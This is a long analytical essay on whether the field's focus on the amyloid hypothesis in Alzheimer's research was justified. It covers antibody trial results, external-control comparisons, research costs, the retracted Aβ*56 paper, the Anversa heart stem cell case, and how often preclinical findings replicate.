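Many Alzheimer's researchers objected to pooling the 17 trials. Twelve tested drugs that missed their main endpoints, three tested aducanumab, and only two tested drugs now in use. Bart De Strooper of UCL told reporters that mixing them "turns therapeutic progress into statistical noise". John Hardy, who helped propose the amyloid hypothesis, said the antibodies aren't interchangeable because they bind different forms of amyloid-beta.

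The arithmetic behind this objection is sound. If two equal-sized trials find a benefit of 0.6 points and fifteen find 0.1, the average is 0.16, which describes neither group. Picking out the two successes afterwards is also risky, because the best of 17 results will look good partly by luck. But luck can't plausibly explain both approvals. Lecanemab and donanemab each beat placebo with p below 0.001, and the chance of two or more such results among 17 trials of useless drugs is about 1 in 30,000.

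Van Weehaeghe, Varrone and colleagues (2026), in *Letter to the editor*, repeated the objection on behalf of Europe's nuclear medicine association. Several of them declared payments from companies that make the drugs or the scanning agents. The Cochrane reviewers, who declared no commercial conflicts, replied that they had also analysed each of the seven antibodies separately and that none reached the thresholds for a meaningful benefit.

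That reply answers the complaint about lecanemab and donanemab only for people who accept the thresholds. The reviewers themselves wrote that 18 months may be too short to detect a meaningful effect in these patients. It would be fairer to conclude that the approved drugs have a real effect, but that at 18 months it is too small to meet a standard very few drugs could meet in that time.

An average that includes antibodies that left the plaque in place can't show whether removing plaque helps, so the advice to study other mechanisms needs different evidence.

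### Whether clearing more plaque helps more

If plaque does harm, drugs that remove more of it should slow decline more. The Cochrane reviewers cited a meta-analysis of 14 randomized trials that found no clear relationship between plaque removal and decline, but an update with 16 trials found one.

Both used the random assignment in each trial to separate the effect of plaque from differences between patients. In its simplest form, the method divides the points a drug saved by the plaque it removed. Donanemab saved about 0.8 points per 100 centiloids, and lecanemab nearly the same. Gantenerumab saved about 0.5 and 0.3 points in its two trials, even though they ran longer. The calculation assumes that an antibody affects patients only by removing plaque. That might be false if swelling does lasting damage or if the drug also removes some other harmful form of amyloid-beta.

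Even if the higher figure is correct, removing all the plaque would leave about two-thirds of the decline. The typical donanemab patient started with about 100 centiloids of plaque, and clearing it would save roughly 0.8 of the 2.4 points that the placebo group lost. Either plaque is only one cause of the damage at this stage, or the damage no longer depends on it.

Defenders of the hypothesis reply that the relationship may not be linear, and that patients benefit once their plaque falls below a certain level. In the gantenerumab trials, just over a quarter of treated patients got below about 24 centiloids, compared with 76% on donanemab. Pang, Brothers and colleagues (2026), most of whom worked at Biogen, found in *Longitudinal clinical outcomes after amyloid clearance in aducanumab phase 3 studies* that aducanumab patients who reached a low plaque level declined less than those who didn't.

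This comparison is weaker than it looks because patients were not randomly assigned to clear their plaque. Those who start with less plaque fall below the clearance threshold sooner, and they may have had milder disease to begin with. *Anti-Amyloid Monoclonal Antibodies in Early Alzheimer Disease*, a 2026 review, includes a similar warning about an analysis of donanemab.

The donanemab trial also produced mixed evidence on tau, which the amyloid hypothesis places after amyloid in the disease process. Blood levels of one form of tau fell, but brain scans showed no difference between the drug and placebo groups in tau tangles in the frontal lobe.

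### After 18 months

At a 2022 conference, drug sponsors accepted that the benefit was tiny but argued that it would grow with time, according to Alzforum's *Could Benefit of Plaque Removal Grow in Time?*. Companies have since followed patients for longer, and the gaps they report have grown. But they offered the drug to everyone once the placebo phase ended, which left no untreated group to compare against.

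One substitute is an external control, a group of similar patients from another study. In *Donanemab in early symptomatic Alzheimer's disease*, Zimmer, Sims and colleagues (2025) compared Lilly's patients with people in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a long-running observational study. They weighted the ADNI group to resemble Lilly's patients. After three years, patients who had started on donanemab were 1.2 points better off than the ADNI group.

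Eisai and Biogen presented five-year results for lecanemab in November 2026. EconoTimes' *Eisai and Biogen Report Five-Year Leqembi Results Against External Cohorts* (2026) reports that treated patients were 1.00 point better off at three years, and 2.05 points at five, than estimated from ADNI, an external group. Over five years, 62% of treated patients moved to a worse stage, against 78% in ADNI. Compared with a second external group, from the BioFINDER study, treated patients were 1.42 points better off at three years and 2.54 at five.

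Changing the comparison group therefore shifted the result by 0.42 points at three years and 0.49 at five, each about as large as lecanemab's benefit in the randomized trial.

Dropout can bias the comparison further. Eisai and Biogen originally assigned 898 people to lecanemab, and 351 stayed on it for all five years. Suppose untreated patients would decline by 2 to 8 points over that time, spread evenly around an average of 5. If only the 40% who declined slowest stayed in the study, their average would be 3.2, and a drug with no effect would appear to reduce decline by 1.8 points. Real dropout doesn't select patients this exactly, and ADNI loses people too. But matching patients on their age and test scores at the start can't correct for who leaves later.

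A better comparison uses the original randomized groups. People who switch from placebo should catch up with those who took the drug from the start if it only eases symptoms, but stay behind if it slows the disease itself. Zimmer and colleagues found that early starters had a 27% lower risk of progressing over three years than people who began 18 months later. This is the best evidence that some benefit lasts, but the three years include the placebo phase, when the difference first appeared, and only people who completed that phase could continue.

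The companies claim even larger effects in ordinary clinics. In December 2026 Eisai and Biogen announced a 76% lower rate of progression to dementia after three years, according to Europa Press' *Lecanemab (Eisai y Biogen) ofrece una tasa de progresión a demencia* (2026). Doctors in these clinics choose whom to treat, and they may favor patients who seem likely to do well. The Cochrane reviewers reject using such data to establish that a treatment works.

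### Removing plaque before symptoms

If amyloid starts the disease but matters less once other damage is under way, treatment should work better in people who have plaque but no symptoms. Lilly is testing this with donanemab in TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3. Lilly's *A Donanemab (LY3002813) Study in Participants With Preclinical Alzheimer's Disease (TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3)* lists 2,996 participants aged 55 to 80, including about 800 who joined later for a one-year study of a different dosing schedule. All had normal cognition and a blood test that indicated amyloid. Participants may stay in the trial for more than six years. The trial was still running in September 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma y prepara el terreno para su tratamiento* (2026).

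Roche has begun a similar test of trontinemab, which attaches gantenerumab to a module that helps it cross from the blood into the brain. In November 2026, Roche (2026) presented early-stage trial data showing rapid amyloid removal. Roche's prevention trial, PrevenTRON, is recruiting in the UK, and Dementia Community's *English NHS Trust opens UK recruitment for the PrevenTRON study* gives 2028 as the expected date for results. Trontinemab could also help show whether gantenerumab failed because too little of it reached the brain.

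These trials are better tests of the amyloid hypothesis than any in the table. If an antibody cleared most of the plaque years before symptoms began and people still declined as fast as untreated people, the hypothesis's defenders would have few explanations left, though they could still argue that treatment should have started earlier.

### What the trials cost

*The Costs of Developing Treatments for Alzheimer's Disease* (Cummings, Goldman and colleagues, 2021) is the usual source for the cost of Alzheimer's drug trials. It estimates that private companies spent $42.5 billion, adjusted for inflation, on 1,099 trials from 1995 to June 2021. Phase 3 trials accounted for 57% of that, about $24 billion. Over the same period the FDA approved six new drugs, five of which only ease symptoms. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Biogen, which had an interest in showing that such drugs are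 expensive to develop.

The $42.5 billion covers all Alzheimer's drugs, with no separate figure for amyloid. Cummings and colleagues counted about 184,000 trial participants, which works out at about $231,000 each. At that average, the 17 antibody trials Cochrane reviewed, with 20,342 participants, would have cost roughly $4.7 billion. They probably cost more, because they were long and needed infusions and repeated brain scans. The estimate also leaves out earlier-phase trials and other amyloid drugs, such as those that block amyloid production.

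The loss from herding is the value of what the money spent on these trials would have produced if companies had not followed one another, minus the value of what it did produce. Even an exact figure for the trials' cost would not be enough to estimate this loss, because the estimate also requires an account of what companies would otherwise have done.

Suppose half of the $4.7 billion was due to herding, and companies would otherwise have spent that half on typical Alzheimer's drugs. Those drugs cost about $7 billion per approval between 1995 and 2021, so the money would have bought about a third of one approved drug. The loss could be larger if the money would have gone to a disease with better prospects. If companies would have paid it to shareholders, patients would have gained no drug.

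The answer also depends on which antibody trials would not have been run. Bapineuzumab and solanezumab failed in 2012. About three-quarters of the participants in the table joined trials that began after that, so abandoning the antibodies then would have saved most of the money. It would also have stopped lecanemab and donanemab, and whether the savings would have justified that depends largely on how much a half-point benefit is worth.

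## Was the convergence on amyloid a mistake at the time?

In 2012 nobody could have known that lecanemab would slow decline by half a point, or that gantenerumab would fail. Judging earlier decisions by those results invites hindsight bias, the tendency, once you know an outcome, to see it as more predictable than it was. Hindsight can make the early enthusiasm for amyloid look foolish because years of trials failed, or make the persistence look wise because of two approvals. It is fairer to judge the decisions by what a well-informed researcher could have concluded at the time.

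### The evidence at four dates

Each row of the table lists what had become important by about that year.

| Year | For amyloid | Against amyloid | Rival ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | APP and presenilin mutations cause early disease; a mouse with a human APP gene develops plaques | Plaque tracks symptoms poorly; the mouse develops no tangles | Loss of acetylcholine, tau, inflammation, herpes virus |
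| 2002 | A vaccine clears plaque in mice; a newly found APP mutation makes amyloid-beta clump more easily | The vaccine inflames some patients' brains | The same, with acetylcholine drugs now on the market |
| 2008 | The vaccine clears plaque in patients | Patients with cleared plaque still die with severe dementia | Also insulin resistance in the brain |
| 2014 | A different APP mutation protects against Alzheimer's | Semagacestat, bapineuzumab and solanezumab fail | Also faulty immune cells, gum-disease bacteria and GLP-1 drugs |

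The Oxford neurobiologist Becky Carlyle calls the early evidence "a pretty good starting point" in Drug Discovery News' *What now for the amyloid hypothesis*. Some people treated it as much more. When Athena's mouse appeared in *Nature* in 1995, an accompanying commentary said the argument over amyloid was settled, "perhaps for good". *Your Review* (2025), an essay by a molecular neuroscientist, points out that the mouse made at least ten times as much APP as the human brain sample it was compared with, so the excess APP might itself have been toxic. Hardy and Higgins had been more careful in 1992, when they wrote that amyloid can also build up in response to an injury to neurons, as Michael Guth notes in his opinion piece *The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine*.

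By 2002 the case for amyloid was stronger. Geneticists had found that mutations in the tau gene cause a different dementia, with tangles but no plaques, so faulty tau can kill neurons without amyloid. APP mutations lead to both plaques and tangles, as one would expect if amyloid comes first. The bad news that year was about safety. Elan's vaccine trial stopped dosing in January 2002 after the first reports of meningoencephalitis, an inflammation of the brain and its lining, according to *Long-Term Follow-Up of Patients Immunized with AN1792*.

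The vaccinated patients then provided the most direct evidence against amyloid. *Targeting Beta Amyloid* describes early autopsies of two who had produced antibodies. In these two, 69% and 89% of the temporal cortex had no plaque, compared with less than 1% in untreated patients. A later follow-up of 80 participants in an early trial found that those vaccinated neither lived longer nor took longer to reach severe dementia. Even patients who had lost almost all their plaque kept declining, though this finding rested on only two people, as Nicoll, Buckland and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Persistent neuropathological effects 14 years following amyloid-β immunization in Alzheimer’s disease*.

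Those two deaths were strong evidence against the hope that clearing plaque would stop the disease in people who already had dementia, but they could not rule out a smaller benefit. If a patient would have reached severe dementia in four years, slowing the decline by a third would delay it to six, and an autopsy in the seventh year would look the same with or without that delay. A 2009 follow-up of a larger trial found that, about 4.6 years after vaccination, patients who had produced antibodies had declined less in daily functioning than those on placebo. But the trial had not randomly assigned who produced antibodies, so those who did may have been healthier to begin with.

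The protective mutation, reported in 2012, was the best new evidence for the amyloid hypothesis in years. Geneticists sequenced the genomes of 1,795 Icelanders and used them to infer rare variants in many more. *Identification of rare variants in Alzheimer's disease* reports that the mutation, which is in the APP gene, was far more common in healthy old people than in people with Alzheimer's, with an odds ratio of 5.29. Carriers without dementia also did better on cognitive tests. The mutation cuts amyloid-beta production by about 40% throughout life, according to *If amyloid drives Alzheimer disease, why have anti-amyloid therapies not yet slowed*. It is too rare to study easily elsewhere, and searches of more than 4,300 white Americans and 11,000 Asians found no carriers.

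Mutations found earlier had linked amyloid to a rare, early-onset form of the disease, while this one linked it to Alzheimer's in old age. But carriers make less amyloid-beta from birth, so the finding was good evidence that prevention could work and much weaker evidence that treatment would help a 75-year-old who already had symptoms.

### Amyloid, then tau, then dying neurons

Schneider-Joseph's *In Defense Of The Amyloid Hypothesis* is one of the most detailed defences written for a general audience. He is an engineer who works in AI safety and spent six months reading the Alzheimer's literature. In his account, most people develop some tau tangles as they age, mainly in regions involved in memory, and the tangles usually stay there. Amyloid builds up separately for 15 years or more without obvious symptoms. Once there is enough of it, the tangles get worse and spread through the brain,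 killing neurons. By then tau no longer needs amyloid to keep spreading.

This sequence explains much of the evidence against amyloid. Plaque correlates poorly with symptoms because the damage comes later, through tau, which correlates with them well. Clearing plaque after symptoms begin should therefore help only a little. The complete set of vaccine autopsies is also consistent with this sequence. Nicoll and colleagues examined 22 participants and found nearly complete plaque removal in five, all of whom had reached severe dementia. Areas of cortex without plaque contained less tau than areas that still had plaque, but tangles had already spread widely.

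An account that explains so many disappointing results risks becoming impossible to refute. To his credit, Schneider-Joseph predicted in 2025 that within 12 years a treatment aimed only at amyloid would slow cognitive decline by at least 75% in a randomized trial. He would consider the prediction refuted early if a safe drug kept amyloid very low in people without symptoms and still made no "substantial progress" towards that figure. A 10% slowing would clearly count against him, but he and his critics could disagree about whether 40% was substantial progress.

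His defence also relies partly on hindsight. Several of the brain-scan studies he cites for the step from amyloid to tau date from 2019 or later. In 2002 researchers could propose this sequence but had no way yet to observe tau spreading in a living brain.

### Amyloid in the definition of the disease

Karl Herrup, a neurobiologist at the University of Pittsburgh, thinks the field came to treat the amyloid hypothesis as dogma. His *Fallacies in Neuroscience* (2022) describes three errors in reasoning. People with Alzheimer's have plaques, but that doesn't show that plaques cause the disease. If plaques did cause it, amyloid-beta would have to be toxic to neurons, but it could be toxic without causing the disease. And amyloid appears before tau, but so does grey hair, so the order doesn't show that amyloid leads to tau.

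These are fair criticisms of weak arguments for amyloid, but his commentary doesn't discuss the genetic evidence. People inherit an APP mutation decades before they become ill, so the mutation can't be a result of the disease.

Herrup's 2021 book, *How Not to Study a Disease*, also objects to making amyloid part of the definition of Alzheimer's, which protects the hypothesis from contrary cases. In the vaccine trial, for example, two patients who died 14 years after vaccination had few or no plaques left, but they had widespread tangles and severe dementia. A scan late in their lives would probably have found little amyloid, and the criteria proposed in 2018, applied literally, would then have ruled out Alzheimer's.

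Some recent criteria also allow an Alzheimer's diagnosis in people without any symptoms, although brain findings are a poor guide to who has dementia, especially in old age (BMJ Future Health, 2026).

Antibody trials can still test the hypothesis under this definition, because they remove amyloid from people who have it. The 2018 criteria also came too late to explain decisions at any of the four dates, though pathologists had long looked for plaques to confirm the diagnosis after death.

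Herrup asks which experimental result the field would accept as proof that the hypothesis is false. Schneider-Joseph has given his own answer, but he doesn't speak for the field. Companies and academics could have agreed on such a result before the large antibody trials began, which would have made it harder to explain away each failure.

### From rare families to ordinary patients

Hussein Yassine, who runs an Alzheimer's research laboratory, accepts that there were good reasons to be enthusiastic about amyloid. In *Have We Misunderstood Amyloid?* (2026), he asks whether researchers generalized too quickly from the inherited disease to the common late-onset form. The inherited mutations act in different ways. For example, many presenilin mutations leave gamma-secretase, the enzyme that makes the final cut, less able to trim amyloid-beta into shorter, less sticky pieces.

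Those mutations should have worried anyone developing semagacestat, which blocked gamma-secretase. If a poorly working enzyme can cause Alzheimer's, blocking it might do harm. The trials, in patients with the common form of the disease, stopped in 2010 after people on the drug did worse. The drug's developers failed to read the genetic evidence closely, and the trial results don't show that amyloid-beta is harmless.

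Schneider-Joseph replies that the two forms are too similar to have separate causes. In both, amyloid first appears in the same brain networks, and tau misfolds into the same shape and spreads from the same region. The similarity makes a shared process likely, but older patients often have several kinds of brain damage at once, so removing amyloid could still help them less.

Strong evidence about inherited disease therefore gave only moderate support to the drug programmes. Suppose a researcher in 2002 was 95% sure that amyloid caused the inherited form. She thought that, if it did, there was a 70% chance it also started the common form, and that, if both were true, there was a 50% chance that treatment after symptoms appeared would not be too late. Her estimate of the chance that removing amyloid would help ordinary patients would then be 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 33%. These numbers are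 invented, but the genetic discoveries made before 2002 were mostly evidence for the first claim, that amyloid caused the inherited form.

### How the rivals have fared

Concentrating on amyloid would have done less harm if the alternatives were no better. Guth sorted 497 phase 2 and phase 3 Alzheimer's trials that ended between 2010 and May 2026. Of these, 153 tested amyloid drugs and only 23 tested tau drugs, but the other trials covered many mechanisms and fared little better. The table shows some of the failures he lists.

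| Drug | What it acts on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pioglitazone | The body's response to insulin | Stopped for lack of efficacy, with 3,494 people enrolled |
| Semaglutide | The GLP-1 receptor | Improved biomarkers but not cognition in two trials with 3,808 people |
| Simufilam | Filamin A, a structural protein | Missed both main endpoints in a trial with 1,125 people |
| AL002 | TREM2, a receptor on the brain's immune cells | Reached its target but had no clinical benefit |
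| Posdinemab | Tau | Johnson & Johnson ended the trial in November 2025 |
| Nivisnebart | The progranulin pathway | Stopped for futility in April 2026 |

Semaglutide had looked especially promising because diabetes patients who took GLP-1 drugs had developed dementia less often. The randomized trials found no cognitive benefit, so those patients may have had a lower risk for reasons unrelated to the drugs.

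Guth argues that companies ignored ideas like these when they launched the 12 largest trials that were later terminated, 11 of which tested amyloid drugs. His evidence is that each trial began after a journal had published an alternative theory, which is a low standard. For example, one solanezumab trial started nine months after researchers reported that amyloid-beta kills microbes in the laboratory, an interesting finding but not a good reason to cancel a trial. Drugs based on two of his alternatives, TREM2 and GLP-1, have since failed in patients too. Because his list includes only terminated trials, it leaves out the main trials of lecanemab and donanemab, which were large enough to qualify, and it can't show how often large amyloid trials fail.

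Broader research might still have helped, even though the rival approaches failed. They had far less laboratory work behind them, and a field that had spent more on inflammation in the 1990s might have designed better drugs. Most of the trials also treated people who already had symptoms. If that is too late for any drug to work, projects with different targets were still correlated bets.

The best sign that a broader search could have succeeded comes from drugs that target tau. Antibodies against tau have done badly, and Patient Care Online's *Alzheimer Disease Drug Development Shifts as Tau Antibody Research Falters* lists failures from Johnson & Johnson, UCB and Lilly. Biogen's diranersen is instead an antisense drug, a short strand of synthetic genetic material that makes cells produce less tau. Doctors inject it into the fluid around the spinal cord. Biogen tested it in about 400 people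 with early Alzheimer's in the phase 2 CELIA trial.

ABC News' *Experimental Alzheimer's drug shows some promise as researchers hunt new approaches* (2026) reports that the lowest dose slowed decline by 26% on one test, about as much as the amyloid antibodies do. Biogen announced in November 2026 that the effect at that dose had reached 38% after 96 weeks, or 1.09 points on the CDR-SB. Catherine Mummery, who led the trial, calls it a proof of concept (Breindl, *Celia trial*, 2026).

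The trial missed its main goal, though, of showing that higher doses work better. *Biogen data highlight promise, questions surrounding tau-targeting Alzheimer's drugs* (Bell, 2026) reports that nobody yet knows why they didn't. Focusing on the dose that happened to do best tends to exaggerate a drug's effect. The 96-week figure is even weaker evidence. *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* (Volpe, 2026) quotes a neurologist who points out that it comes from an open-label extension, in which people knew they were getting the drug, and that some of the original placebo group had received a dose by then.

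Even if a phase 3 trial confirms diranersen's benefit, it won't settle the argument over amyloid, because tau could be the original cause or could do the damage that amyloid sets off. Schneider-Joseph named diranersen as promising before the results came out. A larger tau budget in 2002 also couldn't have produced the drug straight away, because regulators didn't approve the first antisense drug given into the spinal fluid until 2016.

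### Backing amyloid, backing it heavily and staying with it

Backing amyloid was reasonable at all four dates. No rival explanation of Alzheimer's had comparable genetic evidence, and chemists had several ways to act on amyloid-beta. Many critics accept this. *Lost in translation*, which calls for an urgent re-evaluation of the hypothesis, does not rule out a role for amyloid.

Backing amyloid so heavily is harder to defend, especially before 2012. The main doubts were whether the common form of Alzheimer's worked like the inherited form and whether treatment would come too late. Those doubts applied to every amyloid drug for people with symptoms, and adding another programme did nothing to reduce them. A few trials of drugs that reliably cleared plaque would have taught the field more than many trials of drugs that didn't. The harm was probably greatest in laboratory research, where a small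 grant to study a virus or inflammation cost very little compared with a phase 3 trial. Schneider-Joseph points out that by 2020 only 35% of phase 3 trials and 20% of phase 2 trials of disease-modifying drugs targeted amyloid. But he has no such figures for basic research, and the 2020 trials came after the field had begun to diversify.

This criticism applies more to the field as a whole than to any one company. A company choosing its only Alzheimer's programme in 2002 could sensibly have picked amyloid, even if patients would have been better off had some of its competitors picked something else.

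Whether staying with amyloid was a mistake depends on what each failed trial tested. The antibody trials that failed in 2012 were weak tests of the hypothesis, and the protective mutation reported that year was a reason to raise confidence in it. In March 2020, Biogen began an extension trial of aducanumab, a year after announcing that the drug's two main trials were likely to fail. Guth objects to this decision, but by then Biogen had analysed more data and reported a benefit in one of the two trials.

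His better evidence of stubbornness is a study of 445 articles that cited Hardy and Higgins's 1992 paper between 1992 and 2019. About 62% were neutral and 35% positive, and very few were sceptical, despite all the failed trials. Citation habits explain some of this, since scientists seldom cite a paper to attack it, but one would still expect more open doubt after 2012.

The clearest mistake after 2012 was to keep running so many large trials in people who already had symptoms. The vaccine autopsies and the protective mutation both suggested treating people earlier. Prevention trials began, but one of the largest, which started in 2014, used solanezumab, an antibody that doesn't clear plaque. Guth cites 2025 results from families with inherited mutations as the first evidence that an anti-amyloid antibody given before symptoms may delay dementia. Those results come from an open-label extension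 in the rare form of the disease, so they don't answer Yassine's question about ordinary patients.

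## Unreplicated findings that many projects relied on

The genetic evidence for amyloid came from many families and laboratories, so no single error could invalidate it. Other research programmes start from one published experiment. If ten companies build on that experiment and it was wrong, all ten will probably fail.

A finding that many projects rely on can look well tested even if nobody has replicated it, meaning repeated the experiment to check the result. A citation shows only that a later author mentioned the paper, and researchers doing follow-up studies usually assume the result is correct and investigate a different question. A paper can therefore collect thousands of citations without anyone outside the original laboratory confirming its result.

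### The 2006 paper on Aβ∗56

By the early 2000s many researchers suspected oligomers, the dissolved clumps of amyloid-beta, but nobody knew which one was responsible. *A specific amyloid-beta protein assembly in the brain impairs memory* (Lesné, Koh and colleagues, 2006) proposed one. Sylvain Lesné worked at the University of Minnesota in the laboratory of Karen Ashe, whose mice carried a mutated human APP gene. The mice developed memory problems from about six months of age, without losing neurons. At around the same age, an oligomer weighing about 56 kilodaltons, as much as 12 amyloid-beta molecules, appeared in their brains. The team called it Aβ∗56. When they injected it into healthy rats, the rats' memory got worse.

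By 2022 other papers had cited the Aβ∗56 paper more than 2,300 times, making it one of the five most-cited Alzheimer's papers of the period, according to NeurologyLive. But few if any papers on Aβ∗56 came from outside Ashe's and Lesné's laboratories, according to Alzforum's *Sylvain Lesné, Who Found Aβ∗56, Accused of Image Manipulation*. Many researchers told Alzforum that they had tried to find the oligomer and failed. A group at the Uniformed Services University spent about a year trying. Dominic Walsh, then in Boston, got detailed protocols from Ashe and held conference calls with her to work out what his team was doing wrong, but eventually gave up.

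Most of these groups never published their failures. Dennis Selkoe's laboratory did, reporting in 2008 that it could not find Aβ∗56 in human brain tissue or spinal fluid. Others learned of the problem by word of mouth, and John Hardy remembered "chatter" about it at conferences. Someone who only read the literature could easily have missed the problem. *The Toxicity and Polymorphism of β-Amyloid Oligomers*, a 2020 review, describes the toxicity of Aβ∗56 to neurons as generally accepted. A researcher in Düsseldorf complained that peer reviewers kept asking for evidence of Aβ∗56 in samples where the laboratory had never clearly seen it.

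Citations can also make a different experiment look like a confirmation. In a 2008 paper, Bart De Strooper and colleagues wrote that their results "confirm the behavioral effects" of amyloid-beta clumps, and cited the 2006 paper along with six others. They had made their clumps in the laboratory by breaking up amyloid fibres with fats. Their experiment supported the broad idea that dissolved clumps can impair memory in mice, but it didn't test whether Aβ∗56 exists.

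### From suspicious images to a retraction

Matthew Schrag, a neurologist at Vanderbilt University, was examining research behind simufilam, the Cassava Sciences drug that later failed. On PubPeer, a website where scientists discuss published papers, he came across complaints about Lesné's figures. The figures were western blots, in which researchers separate proteins by size and each protein shows up as a dark band. A band is evidence that a protein is present, so someone who copies one can fabricate a result.

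Schrag flagged figures in 20 of Lesné's papers, ten of them about Aβ∗56. Some bands appeared to be duplicates, and some images seemed to combine different experiments. He found nothing suspicious in papers from Ashe's laboratory that Lesné had not co-written. Schrag told NIH and the journals in January 2022. *Science* then did its own investigation for six months, showing the images to two independent image analysts and several Alzheimer's researchers, who agreed that the problems were real. It published Charles Piller's article about the case that July.

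*Nature* retracted the paper in 2024. The *Retraction Note* by Lesné, Koh and colleagues (2024) cites signs of splicing, duplication and "the use of an eraser tool", and says the data cannot be verified from the surviving records. Six of the eight authors agreed to the retraction, one did not respond and Lesné disagreed. *Alzheimer's researcher alleged to have doctored images is leaving UMN* (Ingraham, 2025) reports that the university said in 2023 that its investigation of the *Nature* paper had cleared Lesné of misconduct. Lesné resigned in 2025. In 2026 *Neurobiology of Aging* retracted another paper because it appeared to share an image with the 2006 paper, according to the journal's *Retraction notice* (2026).

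Aβ∗56 may exist despite the manipulated images, and Ashe still defends it. *Aβ∗56 is a stable oligomer that impairs memory function in mice* (Liu, Lapcinski and colleagues, 2024) reasserted the main claim without Lesné as a coauthor. *Amyloid‐ß oligomer Aß∗56 is associated with Alzheimer's dementia independently of amyloid pathology* (Liu, Lapcinski and Ashe, 2025) compared groups of about 20 people with similar amounts of plaque, and reported more Aβ∗56 in the brains of those who had died with dementia than in those with normal cognition. But both studies come from Ashe's laboratory, which has warned that some bands in earlier work could have been artefacts. Detection by an independent laboratory would be much stronger evidence.

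### How much rested on Aβ∗56

Some news reports treated the paper as very influential. NeurologyLive linked it to the growth in NIH funding for amyloid research, and Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News pointed to the $1.6 billion NIH was spending on amyloid in 2022. But that figure covers every project that mentions amyloid, and the whole Alzheimer's budget had grown, so it is very weak evidence of one paper's effect.

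Selkoe and Cummings, in *Letter from Leading Alz Researchers*, took the opposite view, that the 2006 paper had "minimal, if any, impact" on the amyloid hypothesis. Both have a stake in the hypothesis. Selkoe was a director of a company developing amyloid drugs, and Cummings had advised about 30 companies. They also wrote that the field "policed itself" by failing to confirm the result. That is too generous, because most of the failures stayed private. Schrag replied in a letter posted by Retraction Watch (2025) that other papers cited the 2006 paper 256 times in 2020 and 2021 alone. He also listed citations by Hardy, who had said he didn't think he had ever cited the paper.

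Schrag is right that the paper was influential, but a paper can be influential without much depending on it. If the finding were false, the genetic case for amyloid would not change, since the main mutations were known by 1995. The broader idea that oligomers are toxic would lose one piece of support, but it dates from at least 1998, and other laboratories had their own evidence for it, of mixed quality. Charles Glabe, a co-author of the 2006 paper, told Alzforum that oligomers became the suspect "by default", because plaque correlated so poorly with symptoms. That is a good reason to doubt the oligomer idea, whether or not the Aβ∗56 finding is true.

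None of the major antibody programmes depended on the paper. Lecanemab came from Lars Lannfelt's work at Uppsala University on the Arctic mutation, an APP mutation reported in 2001 that makes amyloid-beta clump more easily. Lannfelt said that in 2006 he had thought it highly unlikely that one oligomer caused all the harm. Solanezumab binds single amyloid-beta molecules, while aducanumab and donanemab mainly bind plaque. An Acumen Pharmaceuticals antibody comes closest because it was designed to target oligomers, but Acumen developed it with a synthetic mixture first described in 1998. Ashe, who would have gained from a link to the drugs, said no clinical trial had targeted the type of amyloid-beta she studied.

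The affair still wasted time and money. If 50 laboratories had each spent $200,000 looking for Aβ∗56, the total would have been $10 million, compared with roughly $4.7 billion for the antibody trials.

Testing papers one at a time can miss their combined effect, though. Together, suspect papers could make a field too confident even if it could withstand losing any one of them. Schrag says his work turned up dozens of probable misconduct cases, some closer to the amyloid hypothesis than others. One of the researchers he names, Eliezer Masliah, once directed neuroscience at the National Institute on Aging and now has 32 retractions, according to Retraction Watch's *Former NIH neuroscientist passes 30 retractions* (2026).

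### Heart stem cells

Much more research relied on the work of Piero Anversa, a heart researcher at New York Medical College and later at Harvard's Brigham and Women's Hospital. Cardiologists had long believed that the adult heart can barely replace dead muscle, which is why a heart attack does permanent damage. In 2001 Anversa and colleagues reported in *Nature* that bone marrow cells could rebuild damaged heart muscle in mice. Two years later they reported finding stem cells in the adult heart itself, which they identified by a surface protein called c-kit.

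Two other groups tested the bone marrow claim and reported in *Nature* in 2004 that the cells did not turn into heart muscle. These failures to replicate were public, unlike most of those with Aβ∗56, but the trials went ahead. By 2015 Cochrane reviewers had examined 41 trials of bone marrow cells after a heart attack, with 2,732 patients, and found no convincing benefit. Not all of these trials depended fully on Anversa's claim, because some researchers expected the cells to help by releasing useful chemicals or encouraging new blood vessels to grow.

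The c-kit trials had less other evidence to support them. In a small trial called SCIPIO, doctors took c-kit cells from patients' own hearts, multiplied them and put them back. Anversa's laboratory prepared the cells. The results, published in *The Lancet* in 2011, seemed to show that patients' hearts pumped better. In 2014, researchers tracked c-kit cells in living mice and found that they produced new heart muscle cells at a rate of 0.03% or less, far too few to repair a heart.

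In 2017 the Brigham and its parent company paid $10 million to settle allegations that Anversa's laboratory had used fabricated data to win federal grants. The next year Harvard and the Brigham called for journals to retract 31 of the laboratory's papers, and NIH paused CONCERT-HF, a 125-patient trial that used c-kit cells. *The Lancet* retracted the SCIPIO paper in 2019. The CONCERT-HF results, published in 2021, showed that the cells had not improved the heart's pumping, although patients who received c-kit cells had fewer serious heart problems. The cells might help in some other way, but the trial was small and the original reason for using them no longer held.

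An antibody against plaque could work whether or not Aβ∗56 exists, but a treatment meant to regrow the heart from c-kit cells can't work as intended unless those cells make heart muscle.

### How often published findings hold up

Drug companies often repeat a published experiment before investing in it, and two of them have reported their results. Prinz, Schlange and Asadullah (2011), in *Believe it or not*, surveyed scientists at Bayer about 67 projects, 47 of them on cancer. Bayer's results fully matched the published ones in only 20 to 25% of the projects. In almost two-thirds, the differences delayed or ended the project. The survey relied on answers from 23 scientists and did not name the papers, so outsiders cannot check whether Bayer's experiments were fair tests.

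Glenn Begley and Lee Ellis (2012), in *Raise standards for preclinical cancer research*, reported a worse result from Amgen. Over about ten years, Amgen's scientists tried to confirm 53 "landmark" cancer papers and succeeded with six, or 11%. When they failed, they contacted the original authors and sometimes borrowed their materials. But Amgen had deliberately picked papers with strikingly new claims, which are more likely than average to be wrong, and it didn't publish a list of them either.

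Begley and Ellis also reported that, among papers from the most prestigious journals, those Amgen could not reproduce had an average of 248 citations, compared with 231 for those it could reproduce. Some of the irreproducible papers had led to hundreds of others that built on the finding without testing it.

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers published between 2010 and 2012. It published its peer-reviewed protocols in advance and released its data. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington et al., 2021) reports that the project completed 50 experiments from 23 papers. Where the original had found an effect, the typical effect in the replication was 85% smaller. On a combined measure of success, 40% of these positive findings replicated, as did 80% of findings of no effect.

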